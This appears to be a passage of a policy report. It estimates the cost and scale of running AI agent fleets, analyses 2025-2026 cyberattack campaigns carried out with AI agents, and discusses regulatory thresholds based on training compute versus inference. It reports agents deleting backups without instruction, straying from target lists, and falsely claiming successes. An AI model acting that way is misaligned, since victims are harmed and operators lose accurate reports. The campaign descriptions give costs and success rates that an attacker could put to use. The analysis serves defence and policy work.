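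Epoch AI's speeds assume that every request is new, with no reuse of saved results. This makes the counts too low for agents that read 128,000 tokens per step, because most of their reading would come from storage. The prices suggest an error in the opposite direction, and nobody has published measurements showing which error is larger.

### What one million dollars buys

Using Epoch AI's ratios, an agent that continuously writes 35 tokens per second costs about $1.50 an hour on Kimi K2.6 and $7.50 on Opus 4.7 when the model is rented from a provider.

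Agents on the strongest models have cost more. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an Anthropic research project in which nine agents used roughly $18,000 of compute over a combined 800 hours, or about $22.50 per agent-hour. That probably includes the experiments they ran as well as their tokens. Running a thousand agents for thirty days would cost about $1.1 million at the Kimi price and $16 million at the Anthropic project's rate.

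The two run costs from AISI's test and *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* give a wider spread. A million dollars pays for 100,000 runs at $10 each or 80 runs at $12,500 each. On the table's assumptions, the 100,000 runs would occupy a little more than one rack for a month. If the expensive model succeeds three times in ten, as Mythos Preview did on AISI's corporate network, its 80 runs produce 24 successes on average. The cheaper model would match that if it succeeded once in about 4,200 attempts.

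Whether it can do so depends on the target. Against 100,000 weakly protected organisations, a success rate of one in 4,200 is easy to achieve, and 80 runs can reach only 80 of them. Against a network like AISI's, the cheaper models might never succeed, so 100,000 runs would produce nothing, while seven runs of the expensive model would give a 92% chance of at least one success.

At the more realistic $425 a run estimated earlier, a million dollars buys 2,350 runs of the better model and about 700 successes. The cheap model would need to succeed about 0.7% of the time to match that on the same budget. The better model's advantage therefore depends heavily on what its runs actually cost.

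The same trade-off appears when a user improves one model by letting it work for longer. In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Toby Ord compared making AI more capable through extra training and through extra inference. Developers pay for extra training mostly once, though larger models also cost more to run. They pay for extra inference every time somebody uses the model. He estimated that replacing a tenfold increase in training with inference makes each use ten times as expensive. The same hardware can then run only a tenth as many copies.

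Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, drew the reassuring conclusion that the first dangerously capable systems might cost too much for the world to run many copies. Ord agreed but added that they would get cheaper, and that how quickly they did would determine when they affected society.

### Estimates of total capacity

Most published estimates count AI "workers" by comparing an agent's output with a person's, so they must be converted to get the number of copies.

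Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from October 2025, put the number at about 7 million, with a 90% range from 400,000 to around 300 million. Epoch AI first estimated from OpenAI's hardware and its usage that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. It then divided by the tokens in a day's work, in two ways:

- A person thinks at about 380 words per minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which gives 80 million workers.
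- On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for an hour of human work. That makes 0.8 to 8 million tokens a day and gives 2.4 to 24 million workers.

The 7 million figure is a compromise between the two. Most of the uncertainty is about how many tokens make up a day's work, which better data on chips wouldn't resolve. Epoch AI also stresses that these workers could do only the tasks that AI can already do.

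The 01.me post estimates 6.8 million AI workers for the whole world in early 2026. This is similar to Epoch AI's figure for one company only by coincidence, because the methods differ. One of the post's three approaches divides about $90 billion in annual revenue from AI services by the monthly cost of a worker, so it counts the workers customers were paying for. The post also assumes that each worker runs 160 hours a month and generates about 100 tokens per second. The same capacity used around the clock would support about 1.5 million agents at a time.

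Later estimates are much larger. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the world had AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s in May 2026. By the arithmetic in the table, those chips could run between 16 million and 200 million copies of a model like Kimi K2.6. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, worked from the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits chip production. By their estimate, two more years of production will yield enough hardware for tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the strongest current models, or billions on cheaper ones. They add that delays in building data centres could hold some of that hardware back.

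Some forecasters expect fewer but much faster copies. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario written in 2025, projects that a leading company will run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027, using 6% of its compute. This projection depends on specialised chips and large gains in software efficiency, since ordinary racks are poor at running single copies fast.

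No attacker has access to all the world's chips, so these totals are little help in judging any one operation. They are more relevant to a limit on agents, because they show that a fleet large enough to attack thousands of organisations would be tiny compared with ordinary use.

### The largest disclosed fleets

Companies rarely publish how many agents they run. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. That is about 720,000 agent-hours a day, the same as a thousand agents running for thirty days. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the platform as the company's most-used internal one, so the company's total may be higher.

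These agents made more than a billion decisions that month, or at least one per agent every 80 seconds. If an agent writes about 1,000 tokens per decision, it writes roughly 12 tokens per second, a third of the rate in the table.

Even this fleet probably uses a small part of Anthropic's hardware. Under the table's assumptions, 30,000 agents running a model the size of Kimi K2.6 would need between 17 and 200 racks. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Anthropic used the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025, or about 6,600 racks, so the agents would need at most about 3% of that hardware. Anthropic's own models may be larger, which would raise the share.

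In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, its research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays, or about 25 agent-hours, for every human workday by mid-August. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at list prices. Dividing the two suggests a cost of at least $24 per agent-hour, and probably more, because the heaviest users raise average spending well above the median. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) gives a median of $2,400 a day in October and a 90th percentile of $23,000. At $24 an hour, $23,000 a day would keep about 40 agents running around the clock for one person.

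Defenders also run agents in large numbers. In *How we average 77,800 agent investigations a day on one shared harness*, the security company Abnormal AI reports that its agents were investigating suspicious emails at a rate of about 2.3 million a month in October 2026. The company says that its throughput depends mainly on inference, and that adding workers can't overcome its model providers' rate limits. Those limits may restrict how many copies of a commercial model a user can run well before money does.

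### How quickly the numbers change

The capacity of AI chips to run agents is growing faster than their raw computing capacity. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* finds that, between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, inference capacity grew 4.6 times while raw computing capacity grew only 2.6 times. Agents that carry a long record need a lot of fast memory, which the newest chips provide. The Russian article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) gives a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1 for the growth in inference capacity, but reports that a test on the newer model Kimi K3 reached only about half the modelled speed. It also reports that Epoch AI expects growth to slow. The latest chips run about eight times as many agents as Nvidia's earlier H200, but the next generation should run only 2.2 times as many as the latest.

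The price of a given level of performance has fallen even faster, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the level, according to Epoch AI's key figures. At those rates, a $10 run would cost between about $1.10 and one cent a year later. The drop reflects both cheaper hardware and smaller models that match older, larger ones.

Evidence on the price of a completed task is mixed. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models use fewer tokens on cyber tasks that earlier models could already solve, and Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 could do an hour's debugging for $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for an engineer. But Ord describes an early version of OpenAI's o3 model writing as much text as the Encyclopædia Britannica to solve a puzzle that his ten-year-old could finish in a couple of minutes.

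Much of this conflict comes from comparing different kinds of task. The cost of a fixed task falls every year, but the hardest task a new model can just manage often takes a very large number of tokens. OpenAI reports that the median researcher's spending rose about fourfold between mid-August and October, but it doesn't say how much of the increase paid for harder tasks and how much for more tasks.

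Demand could also push prices up. Epoch AI estimates that the supply of tokens from a fixed model grows 3.4-fold a year and demand about tenfold, though its measures of demand are rough. It expects the largest models to become more expensive as a result, while everyday users move to smaller ones. That would make it harder to run thousands of copies of the best model, but would do little to stop anyone from running as many copies of the previous year's best model.

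Open-weight models make roughly last year's capability available at a lower price. In May 2026 Kimi K2.6 scored about the same on Epoch AI's general capability index as GPT-5 had the previous August, a lag of about nine months. It cost $4 per million output tokens, against $30 for GPT-5.5. The lag was shorter on AISI's corporate network, which Kimi K3 completed by late July, less than four months after Mythos Preview, though less reliably. If an open-weight model matched Mythos Preview after nine months, and prices fell at the slowest rate in Epoch AI's range, a $425 run would cost about $80. A million dollars would then buy about 12,000 attempts, and the model's developer could not see them.

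## Attack campaigns run with AI agents in 2025 and 2026

The attackers in the best-known campaigns seem to have used far less than a million dollars' worth of compute. Of six campaigns that companies described between November 2025 and October 2026, only two have published cost estimates, one of about $5,000 and the other of at most $18,000. These cases show what agents can do against real organisations on a modest budget. Nobody varied the number of agents while keeping the model and the targets the same, so the cases are not experiments.

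Security companies learned about several of these campaigns from machines that the attackers had failed to secure. In *Inside Cairn* (2026), Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge describes searching the internet for open control panels of Cairn, an open-source platform that coordinates AI agents. He found more than 20 that he judged likely to be malicious. He was following up a report by Gambit Security, an Israeli company that had recovered the server of a group stealing payment cards. The Gambit figures in this report come from two news articles, TechRadar's *Massive Chinese hack uses AI agents to steal over 600,000 credit cards* and, in Japanese, @IT's *ECサイトを侵害してカード情報60万件超が流出 複数のAIエージェントが役割分担*. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes another exposed server, which an attacker had used to break into websites.

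The other campaigns were discovered in different ways. GreyNoise, a company that studies attacks by running sensors that attract them, tracked an attacker who targeted servers running PaperCut, an office printing program. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* covers the same campaign, using files that the attacker had left in an open directory. BNO News' *China-backed hackers used AI to launch one of the first autonomous cyberattacks* (2025) reports that Anthropic noticed its own model, Claude, being used in an espionage campaign. Amazon reported in February 2026 that an attacker had used AI to get into more than 600 firewall devices in 55 countries.

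| Campaign | Observer and status of figures | Agents at once | Targets and breaches | Time | AI cost | What limited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage, September 2025 | Anthropic, from its own service (vendor claim) | – | About 30 tried, a small number breached | – | – | Anthropic suspended the accounts |
| Firewall devices, reported February 2026 | Amazon (vendor claim) | – | Over 600 devices in 55 countries | – | – | Attacker gave up on hardened targets |
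| Websites, reported April 2026 | The DFIR Report, from an exposed server (vendor claim) | – | Millions scanned, over 900 breached | – | – | Operator pursued only selected victims |
| Card theft, from July 2026 | Gambit, from the attacker's server (vendor claim) | About 3 scans (calculated) | At least 27 companies breached | Usually under a day per success | $12,000–18,000 in total | Still running when reported |
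| PaperCut servers, 31 August to 2 September 2026 | GreyNoise, tracking the attacker (vendor claim) | "Hundreds" | 440 systems breached, full control at 12 organisations | About 49 hours | – | Attacker did not follow up most breaches |
| Online shops, from 25 September 2026 | Fagerland, from open control panels (vendor claim) | Perhaps 5 to 50 projects (calculated) | Over 1,200 tried, over 100 breached | About 23 hours per success | About $5,000 | About 11 in 12 attempts failed |

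A dash marks a missing figure. The companies behind these claims sell AI models or security services, so they gain from public attention to attacks like these. The last campaign has the most outside confirmation. Reuters identified victims through its own review of the hacker's activity, according to its report in The Business Times, *AI agents targeted 1,200 websites and compromised more than 100*. Four companies acknowledged an incident, including the farm equipment maker Deere and the appliance company SharkNinja. Deere said it had no sign that anyone had reached sensitive information, and SharkNinja said the hack had affected only a separate product-support site.

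### A cheap model against more than a thousand shops

The operator of this campaign wrote in Chinese, ran 14 control panels and apparently fed them tasks automatically. A typical task listed shopping sites in the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia that had already been verified as real. The instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long, and the agents then worked without supervision. The aim seems to have been to gain lasting access to shops and payment systems and make money from it later.

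The often repeated cost of $50 per success is a rough estimate, and TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* notes that it doesn't come from a confirmed bill. According to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты взломали более 100 сайтов компаний* (2026), NorForge put the average cost of a project at about $5, including failures and projects that ended early, and the average success rate at about 10% across several groups with different aims. Dividing $5 by 10% also gives $50, but both calculations probably rest on the same estimate of token prices. Fagerland inferred the model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, from the name of a software component. Even if the true cost were five times higher, $250 would be a small sum for access to a company's shop.

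Cheap tokens may also have allowed very long attempts. At the price AISI published for DeepSeek V4-Pro, $5 would buy about 400 million tokens, four times the largest budget in AISI's tests. The agents may therefore have used far more tokens per attempt than evaluators allow when they rate models.

Reuters reports that a successful intrusion typically took 23 hours, but *Hackers Use AI Agents To Make Over 1,200 Break-In Attempts* gives 23 hours as the rough average for all attacks and mentions one project that ran for more than five days. It also attributes 1,139 of the 1,269 projects that NorForge tracked to the Chinese-language group. If all 1,139 averaged 23 hours, they took about 26,000 hours in total, so roughly 50 were running at once, on average, during the three weeks. If only the successes took 23 hours, they account for about 2,300 hours, or about five projects at once, and the running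 time of the failures is unknown. Each project can use more than one agent, so the number of agents running at once could be higher than either figure.

As a rough estimate from the same numbers, a thousand agents working for thirty days could complete about 31,000 projects of 23 hours each, assuming one agent per project. At the same success rate and price, they would breach about 2,600 shops for about $160,000. But the attacker would need 31,000 shops as weak as the first 1,200, and would probably attack the easiest ones first.

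### Hundreds of servers in two days

The PaperCut campaign reached its victims much faster. PaperCut's developer published a warning about the flaws on 27 August. The attacker started work on the afternoon of 31 August and broke into a first real target just under four hours later. The full campaign began the next morning, about 18 hours after the attacker started work. Its agents broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. They had broken into more than 223 systems by the end of that day and 440 by the following afternoon.

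It is less clear that the number of agents produced this speed. GreyNoise reports that the attacker used hundreds of agents running on a DeepSeek model. The files that Blackpoint recovered contain a program that could work on 200 targets at once and retry failures for up to 100 rounds. Such a program runs on an ordinary computer and uses no tokens while it works, and one agent could have written it and repaired it when it failed. Both accounts could be true, because agents may have managed the program or dealt with victims after the break-in, but neither company reports how much of the work the agents did and how much the program did.

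This is a problem for the claim that harm depends on how many copies run, because once a model has written a program that attacks many targets, the program's reach depends almost entirely on how many vulnerable systems exist. If such a program did most of the parallel work in this campaign, a count of agents or tokens would have missed that work. Attackers also used automated tools to break into many systems long before AI agents existed. Blackpoint concludes that AI's main effect here was to reduce the human labour of writing, repairing and managing the tools, and that the attack methods were familiar.

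Blackpoint's files also show that the attacker gave the program a list of 517 targets on 1 September, and a summary from the same day sorts 291 failed targets by cause. If those failures came from the same list, the attacker breached the other 226, which fits GreyNoise's count of more than 223 that day. The attacker then changed the program to deal with particular causes of failure and tried again while adding new targets. The number of breached systems nearly doubled on the second day. Shi and colleagues saw a similar gain when they told an agent why it had failed. The published counts don't show how many of the later successes were retries.

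The number of available targets probably limited the campaign more than computing power did. The attacker's broadest list had 4,107 addresses, and checks for working PaperCut servers narrowed it down. A thousand extra agents could have found more of these servers a little sooner, but would not have increased the number that existed.

The speed also made the campaign harder to control. The attacker had a list of 28 countries to avoid, yet 20 of the 440 breached systems were in those countries, including nine in South Africa and five in Brazil. GreyNoise suggests that the agents deviated from their instructions, though the reason is uncertain. Blackpoint offers some evidence for a more ordinary explanation, since the files show that the attacker changed the list during the campaign.

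### Smaller campaigns that took more from each victim

The card thieves described by Gambit got further into some of their victims' systems. Gambit counted 105 attack projects between 10 and 15 September and confirmed breaches at 27 companies "to varying degrees". Two of those companies together lost more than 600,000 valid card records. Gambit confirmed that the group had installed code to capture customers' card details at 19 companies, and linked more than 100 infected sites to the operation.

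The cost of around $25 per target given in news reports is an average over 101 scans for weaknesses and leaves out the work after a break-in. The group spent about $7,000 on model use in the four weeks to 25 August, and Gambit estimates that the total reached $12,000 to $18,000 by mid-September. Divided among 27 companies, that total comes to between $440 and $670 each, roughly ten times the estimate for the online-shop campaign. It would fall below $180 if every infected site counted as a separate victim.

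Few copies seem to have been involved. One of the group's scanning tools ran for a total of 633 hours between 23 and 31 August, an average of about three scans at a time, though this leaves out the other agents the group used for the break-ins. The operator was much more involved than in the shop campaign. The agent that directed the attacks received 1,951 typed instructions over 260 sessions, but only a few for each target. It also ran on a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, because newer models had refused the group's requests. The extra depth could have come from the better model, the human steering or the choice of victims, but nothing suggests that it came from the number of copies.

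The agents also did damage that the operator may not have wanted. At one bicycle retailer, a clean-up step deleted 180 database tables, including backups that staff had made. The number of agents had little to do with this harm, since a single careless instruction was enough to cause it.

The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 was narrower still. Anthropic attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Anthropic says Claude did 80% to 90% of the work and people stepped in only a handful of times in each attempt. Claude sometimes gave its users wrong information, such as passwords that didn't exist, so somebody had to check its results.

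Anthropic ended that campaign by suspending the accounts, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Anthropic розкриває першу зафіксовану кампанію «кібершпигунства, організованого AI», що використовувала Claude*. It could do this because the attackers were using its service. If the PaperCut attacker ran the DeepSeek model on their own hardware, no developer could have cut them off this way, but the published reports don't specify where the model ran.

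An earlier case in August 2025 also involved many victims and probably few copies of the AI. Semafor's *Hackers use Anthropic’s AI in large-scale cybercrime attempt* (2025) reports that one hacker used Anthropic's coding tool to extort at least 17 companies. The model helped break in, choose which data to take and write the threats. The AI did the work that follows a break-in, which usually takes a criminal group the most time per victim.

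### Copies, running time and weak targets

These campaigns reached many victims mostly because the targets were weak. Every attacker with many victims tried many organisations and got into those its model or program could easily enter. The attacker described by The DFIR Report succeeded against fewer than one target in a thousand, and the one described by Amazon gave up on hardened targets. In the PaperCut campaign, hundreds of installations of one product had the same flaw, and at least one target escaped because a commercial filtering service blocked the attack.

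The number of copies still matters because an attacker running more of them can get through a list of targets faster. If attempts in the shop campaign averaged 23 hours, one agent working alone would have needed about three years to make them all. Running about 50 at once cut that to three weeks. By the expected-successes formula, twice as many agents would probably have broken into nearly twice as many shops in that time. Running more copies helped only because each attempt took so long. When an attempt takes seconds, as in the main wave of the PaperCut campaign, one ordinary program can get through the whole list.

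Longer running time also seems to have helped against particular targets. Fagerland told Reuters that when the agents failed to break into a large company's main application, they searched for other systems connected to the company, found one with a weakness, and got in after hours of trial and error. An opportunistic human attacker would probably have moved on to another target. AISI measured this kind of gain in its budget tests, but this is only one story, and Fagerland chose it because it impressed him.

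Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, describes an October 2026 attack on OpenCode, a coding platform whose founder said that an AI model had been attacking its systems for 48 hours without a break. The attackers got into the accounts of 1.4% of users and spent their money, in some cases as much as $1,700. Forlini doesn't say when during the attack they got in, so it is unclear how much the long running time added to the harm.

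Repeating the shop campaign with a stronger model and the same number of agents would probably raise the success rate. AISI's tests suggest this, as does the contrast between the shop campaign and Gambit's card thieves. But the two groups picked different victims and counted success differently, so comparing them doesn't show how large the effect is.

### Numbers and depth

The PaperCut campaign has the best data on depth, because GreyNoise recorded how far the attacker got on each system:

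- The attacker broke into 440 systems.
- It collected passwords or similar credentials from 280 of them (64%).
- It took deeper system or network secrets from 147 (33%).
- It gained full control of the network at 12 organisations (2.7%).

Twelve is a small share of 440, but the attacker had full access to the networks of those 12 organisations. An attacker who breaks into 440 places will find a few with poor internal security, so the number of break-ins did lead to deep access in some of them. It did not help the attacker get deep into any particular organisation chosen beforehand. That may not matter to a criminal who wants money, but it matters a great deal to a government that wants to get into one ministry.

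The low share doesn't prove that the agents had reached their limit. Where the attacker gained full control, it took between five and 144 minutes. GreyNoise attributes delays of several days at some victims solely to the attacker's failure to act. The attacker may have lacked the time or interest to follow up the other organisations, or may have been collecting access to sell. If so, more agents working on the later steps might have produced many more than 12. GreyNoise also reports that the first hour's break-ins led to full control at eight organisations. The attacker may have focused on the early victims, but the result fits equally well with those victims being the weakest.

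None of these records shows a large group of agents breaking into one well-defended organisation that the attacker had chosen. The closest case is still the July attack on Hugging Face.

### Saxe's objection

Security researcher Joshua Saxe thinks much of the worry about attack volume rests on a wrong model of attackers. In *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks*, he responds to predictions that Claude Mythos would cause a huge rise in attacks by making flaws so cheap to find. He argues that if more capability automatically meant more attacks, chatbots would already have caused a surge in fraudulent messages, voice models in phone scams, and deepfakes in misinformation. These tools are now almost free and need no special skill, but he thinks attackers have adopted them gradually, and much less than the loudest forecasters expected.

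Saxe's explanation is that attackers use whatever method gets them their result most easily in their own circumstances, and for most of them simple, old methods already work. A shortage of newly discovered flaws isn't holding them back, so a larger supply won't make them attack much more. Turning a new flaw into a working operation also takes more skill and infrastructure than running a larger phishing business. He does expect attackers to adopt AI, slowly but at a rising rate. He would ask which groups a new model enables to do something they couldn't do before, what they would do with it, and how far habits and organisation would slow them down.

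The campaigns support part of this. The PaperCut attacker used flaws that the developer had announced four days earlier. Fagerland found only financially motivated criminals. The attacker described by the DFIR Report broke into more than 900 sites but followed up only selected ones, so it was not short of exploits.

Other evidence fits Saxe's argument less well. Many of the companies that Gambit's card thieves attacked ran custom-built software. A flaw in such software is worth little except to a thief interested in that particular company, so a skilled person would seldom spend a day looking for one, but an agent that costs a few dollars a day can. The cost of finding flaws probably did limit attacks on these targets, and that limit has now largely gone, as Irregular expected.

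Saxe's objection also concerns one step of an attack, the discovery of flaws. He names operations as a harder step, but agents can do much of that work too. In the campaigns they sorted targets, tracked progress, fixed broken tools and wrote to victims. If the labour of running operations kept the number of attacks down, cheap copies of a moderately skilled model matter more than the discovery of rare flaws. That would support the claim about scale even if Saxe is right about exploits.

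Profit may become the next limit on the scale of these campaigns. The intruders in the shop campaign got into more than 100 companies in three weeks, but Reuters could not establish how much data they took, and nobody has reported that they made money. GreyNoise can't tell whether the PaperCut attacker meant to steal data, install ransomware or hand the access over to others. The thieves Gambit described did take a large number of cards, for about three cents or less per valid record, but they also had to install code at each shop and deal with what the agents broke.

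### Attack volumes

Data on the total number of attacks would be the best test of Saxe's view, but the published figures measure other things. A Paris Peace Forum white paper (2026) reports that AI-enabled operations by attackers rose by about 89% in 2025, according to industry data on more than 250 groups. This figure counts operations in which attackers used AI, so it would rise if a group carried out the same number of attacks but started using a chatbot to write its messages. The 89% rise therefore mostly shows adoption of AI, which Saxe also expects. The Forum also reports that the time between first probing a target and exploiting a flaw has fallen from weeks to hours in some cases, which would show that attacks got faster even if their number had not changed.

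One reader of Saxe's essay replied with figures from the FBI's annual reports, which put losses from internet crime at $4.2 billion in 2020 and $20.9 billion in 2025. The reader describes this as steady growth of 20% to 30% a year, but the totals imply about 38%. This fivefold increase in five years is hard to reconcile with Saxe's claim that the flood never came.

But it is weak evidence that AI caused the growth. The period began almost three years before capable chatbots were widely available, and the totals include many kinds of crime that need no AI. They also count losses that victims reported to the FBI, so they can rise because more people report or each theft is larger. Saxe could accept all these figures and still say that criminals were growing their business by old methods.

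Other evidence is more recent but less precise, as it does not include the number of attacks. The security company Bitsight said in October 2026 that discussion of autonomous agents was surging on criminal forums. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Forlini that autonomous attacks are becoming more common, mainly because the tools have improved greatly in the past year. Both statements suggest that attackers now want to use agents, a change in behaviour that Saxe said to look for.

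Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), of Anthropic, analysed 832 accounts from a year of the company's investigations into misuse for cyber operations. Verizon included some of the results in its annual report on data breaches. The accounts can show what attackers ask a model to do, but not how common AI-assisted attacks are, because they include only people who used Anthropic's models and whom Anthropic caught.

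Almost all the volume data also ends in 2025, before the release of the models that prompted the argument. The campaigns from August to October 2026 came close together, which may mean attacks by agents have increased. It may also mean researchers learned where to look, as Fagerland did after reading Gambit's report.

### The attackers nobody sees

Fagerland notes that he saw no obvious state-sponsored activity on the open panels, and he assumes that such attackers know how to secure a control panel. Most of the agent interfaces he found required a login, so he could not look inside them. His sample therefore consists of careless criminals, as do the groups that Gambit, Blackpoint and the DFIR Report found through exposed servers.

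The other ways of finding campaigns are biased in the same direction. GreyNoise's sensors detect attackers who probe large parts of the internet, but would miss a patient operation against one organisation. Anthropic can detect only the misuse of its own models. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on private hardware, works on a few targets and makes no mistakes would escape all of these methods. The known cases therefore probably overstate how often agents are used for broad, shallow campaigns. They are also poor evidence about whether many agents can penetrate a chosen target deeply, because the sample excludes the groups most likely to try.

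Unlike ordinary breach reports, the exposed panels record failures as well as successes, which is why we have a success rate for the shop campaign. A victim's report can show that an attack worked, but not how many other companies the same attacker tried. Most older figures for the cost and success rate of human attackers also lack this information, so it is hard to say how much cheaper the agents are.

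The success counts may still be too high. Agents wrote much of the record on such servers themselves, and they sometimes claim successes that didn't happen, as Shankar found. Gambit says it checked the agents' reports against other evidence where it could, and that what it recovered is incomplete, so the true number of victims could also be larger. The Next Web could not independently confirm all the intrusions in the shop campaign. If a quarter of that campaign's claimed successes were false, the cost per real success would rise only from $50 to about $67. The same error rate among the 12 organisations under full control in the PaperCut campaign would matter more, though GreyNoise's count doesn't appear to rest on agents' reports alone.

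The campaigns also can't simply be added together, because some of the victims, or even some of the attackers, may be the same. The thieves Gambit described and the shop campaign NorForge described both used Cairn, worked in Chinese and attacked online retailers within weeks of each other. NorForge's count was also made while the activity was still going on, and new panels appeared as Fagerland searched.

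## What a limit could measure: training compute, tested capability or scale of use

Breaking into a computer is a crime however many agents the intruder runs. Rules on AI apply before any crime, mostly to the companies that develop models, and they need some measurable quantity to decide which models and companies to cover. Laws mostly go by the amount of computation used in training, and developers' own rules go by test results. Neither measure changes when a user runs a thousand agents instead of one.

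### What current rules measure

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the European Commission's online text of the rule as it stood in July 2026, a model can qualify in three ways:

- Its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, in which case the Act presumes that it has high-impact capabilities.
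- Technical tools such as benchmarks show that it has those capabilities.
- The Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

In making such a decision, the Commission weighs criteria from an annex to the Act. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* gives examples, including the number of business and end users, the model's autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use. For models that run agents, the AI Act Service Desk advises that autonomy or tool use can be the deciding factor. The number of users is the closest these rules come to measuring scale, but it counts customers rather than agents. A model with ten thousand customers who each run one agent would score higher on this criterion than a model with one customer who runs ten thousand agents.

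A US federal executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. California's SB 53 uses the same number, and *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) notes that the law combines it with a revenue threshold to select the firms that must meet its transparency requirements. A developer's revenue rises as customers use its models more, but it doesn't measure how much any one customer uses them. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and GovAI, counts New York's legislation among the rules that also focus on developers' decisions about building and releasing models.

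Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared the EU threshold, the revoked US order and the UK's voluntary code, and found that none attaches any duty to inference. That is accurate for what triggers the duties, but Ord points out that once the EU rules cover a model, the code of practice that spells out the developer's duties requires the developer to account for inference compute.

Developers' own frameworks use tested capability, and a high rating usually leads to restricted access. The developer filters or refuses some requests, or gives the full model only to customers whose identity it has checked. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused most of the offensive tasks that Kassianik and colleagues gave it until OpenAI had verified their account. These restrictions determine who can use a capability, but a verified customer can still run as many agents as its budget and the provider's rate limits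 allow.

### How extra inference weakens a training threshold

Toby Ord made the argument against training thresholds twice in 2025, more strongly the first time. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) is his February version. It offers a rule of thumb for converting inference into an equivalent amount of training, with both measured in orders of magnitude (factors of ten):

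effective training = actual training + 0.7 × extra inference

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 operations, well below both the EU and US thresholds, and a user then gives it 10,000 times the usual inference. By the rule, the model would perform like one trained with 10^26.8 operations, which is above both thresholds. The user wouldn't need to do this for every task, because a very large increase on a few important tasks would be enough to cause harm.

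Ord saw a serious problem with adding inference to the threshold. Training thresholds are meant to regulate "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects", whereas a threshold that included inference would depend on what each user did with the model. This objection applies to every measure of scale.

In October he wrote that inference scaling "complicates" thresholds, whereas in February he had written of "breaking" them. He gave two reasons for keeping them. Models with a lot of training also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable models will probably still be those trained with the most compute, and the techniques for using more inference tend to plateau. He suggested that a regulator could add a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24, for models trained to use long inference well, though this would make the threshold less clear-cut. Or it could rely more on capability tests with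 large inference budgets, which he thinks EU law allows and SB 53 does not.

Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, a 2026 paper, turns the argument into three complaints about current rules. Developers can stay below the training threshold and make up the difference with inference. Safety tests at a fixed budget don't describe a model that users later run with a bigger one. And outside auditors often can't see a model's reasoning, or can't trust that the visible reasoning is what produced the answer. The paper proposes a reform for each:

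- Providers declare the maximum reasoning budget per call, meaning per single request to the model.
- Evaluators test for dangerous capabilities at the largest budget that the provider allows.
- Providers keep full records of the model's reasoning in high-risk uses, for auditors to read on request.

All three could go into the EU's code of practice without a new law, and none needs a research breakthrough. Caparelli Piochi accepts that the budget declaration works only where a provider controls the hardware. Developers of open-weight models could do no more than publish the information with the model.

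The main example is DeepSeek-R1, which matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 although its developer trained it with only about 3.5 × 10^24 operations. This shows that training compute can be a poor guide to capability. It is weaker evidence about inference, because o1 also reasons at length before it answers, so R1's advantage may lie in more efficient training. The budget declaration also has a gap, because a hacking agent makes hundreds or thousands of calls and little can be inferred about the total from a maximum per call. Testing at the largest allowed budget is the most useful of the three reforms for cyber risk, as long as the budget covers a whole attempt.

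### Training compute as a cheap first filter

The best defence of training-compute thresholds is that they don't need to be accurate, because they only have to pick out a small group of models that deserve closer examination. A developer knows a model's training compute before anyone uses the model, without running any tests. The great majority of developers are far below the threshold and don't have to do anything. Both Ord and Ansari would keep thresholds for this purpose.

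*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) tests whether inference has already made training compute thresholds useless. Ruiloba Portilla did the work on a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has a stake in the answer because it has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10^24 operations. Using public benchmark results, he found that models with more training scored higher at every inference budget and that scores stopped rising beyond a certain number of tokens. He estimates that offsetting a tenfold cut in training compute takes about 25 times as much inference compute.

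That is the same exchange rate as Ord's, since 1 divided by 0.7 is about 1.4. The post's example implies a better rate for inference. On a science test, a model needed 1.6 million tokens to match the score that a model with ten times the training reached with 111,300, so it used 14 times as many. The two sources differ on the plateau, the point where more inference stops raising scores. If it comes early, no amount of inference can bring a model trained with 10^24 operations to the level of one trained with 10^27.

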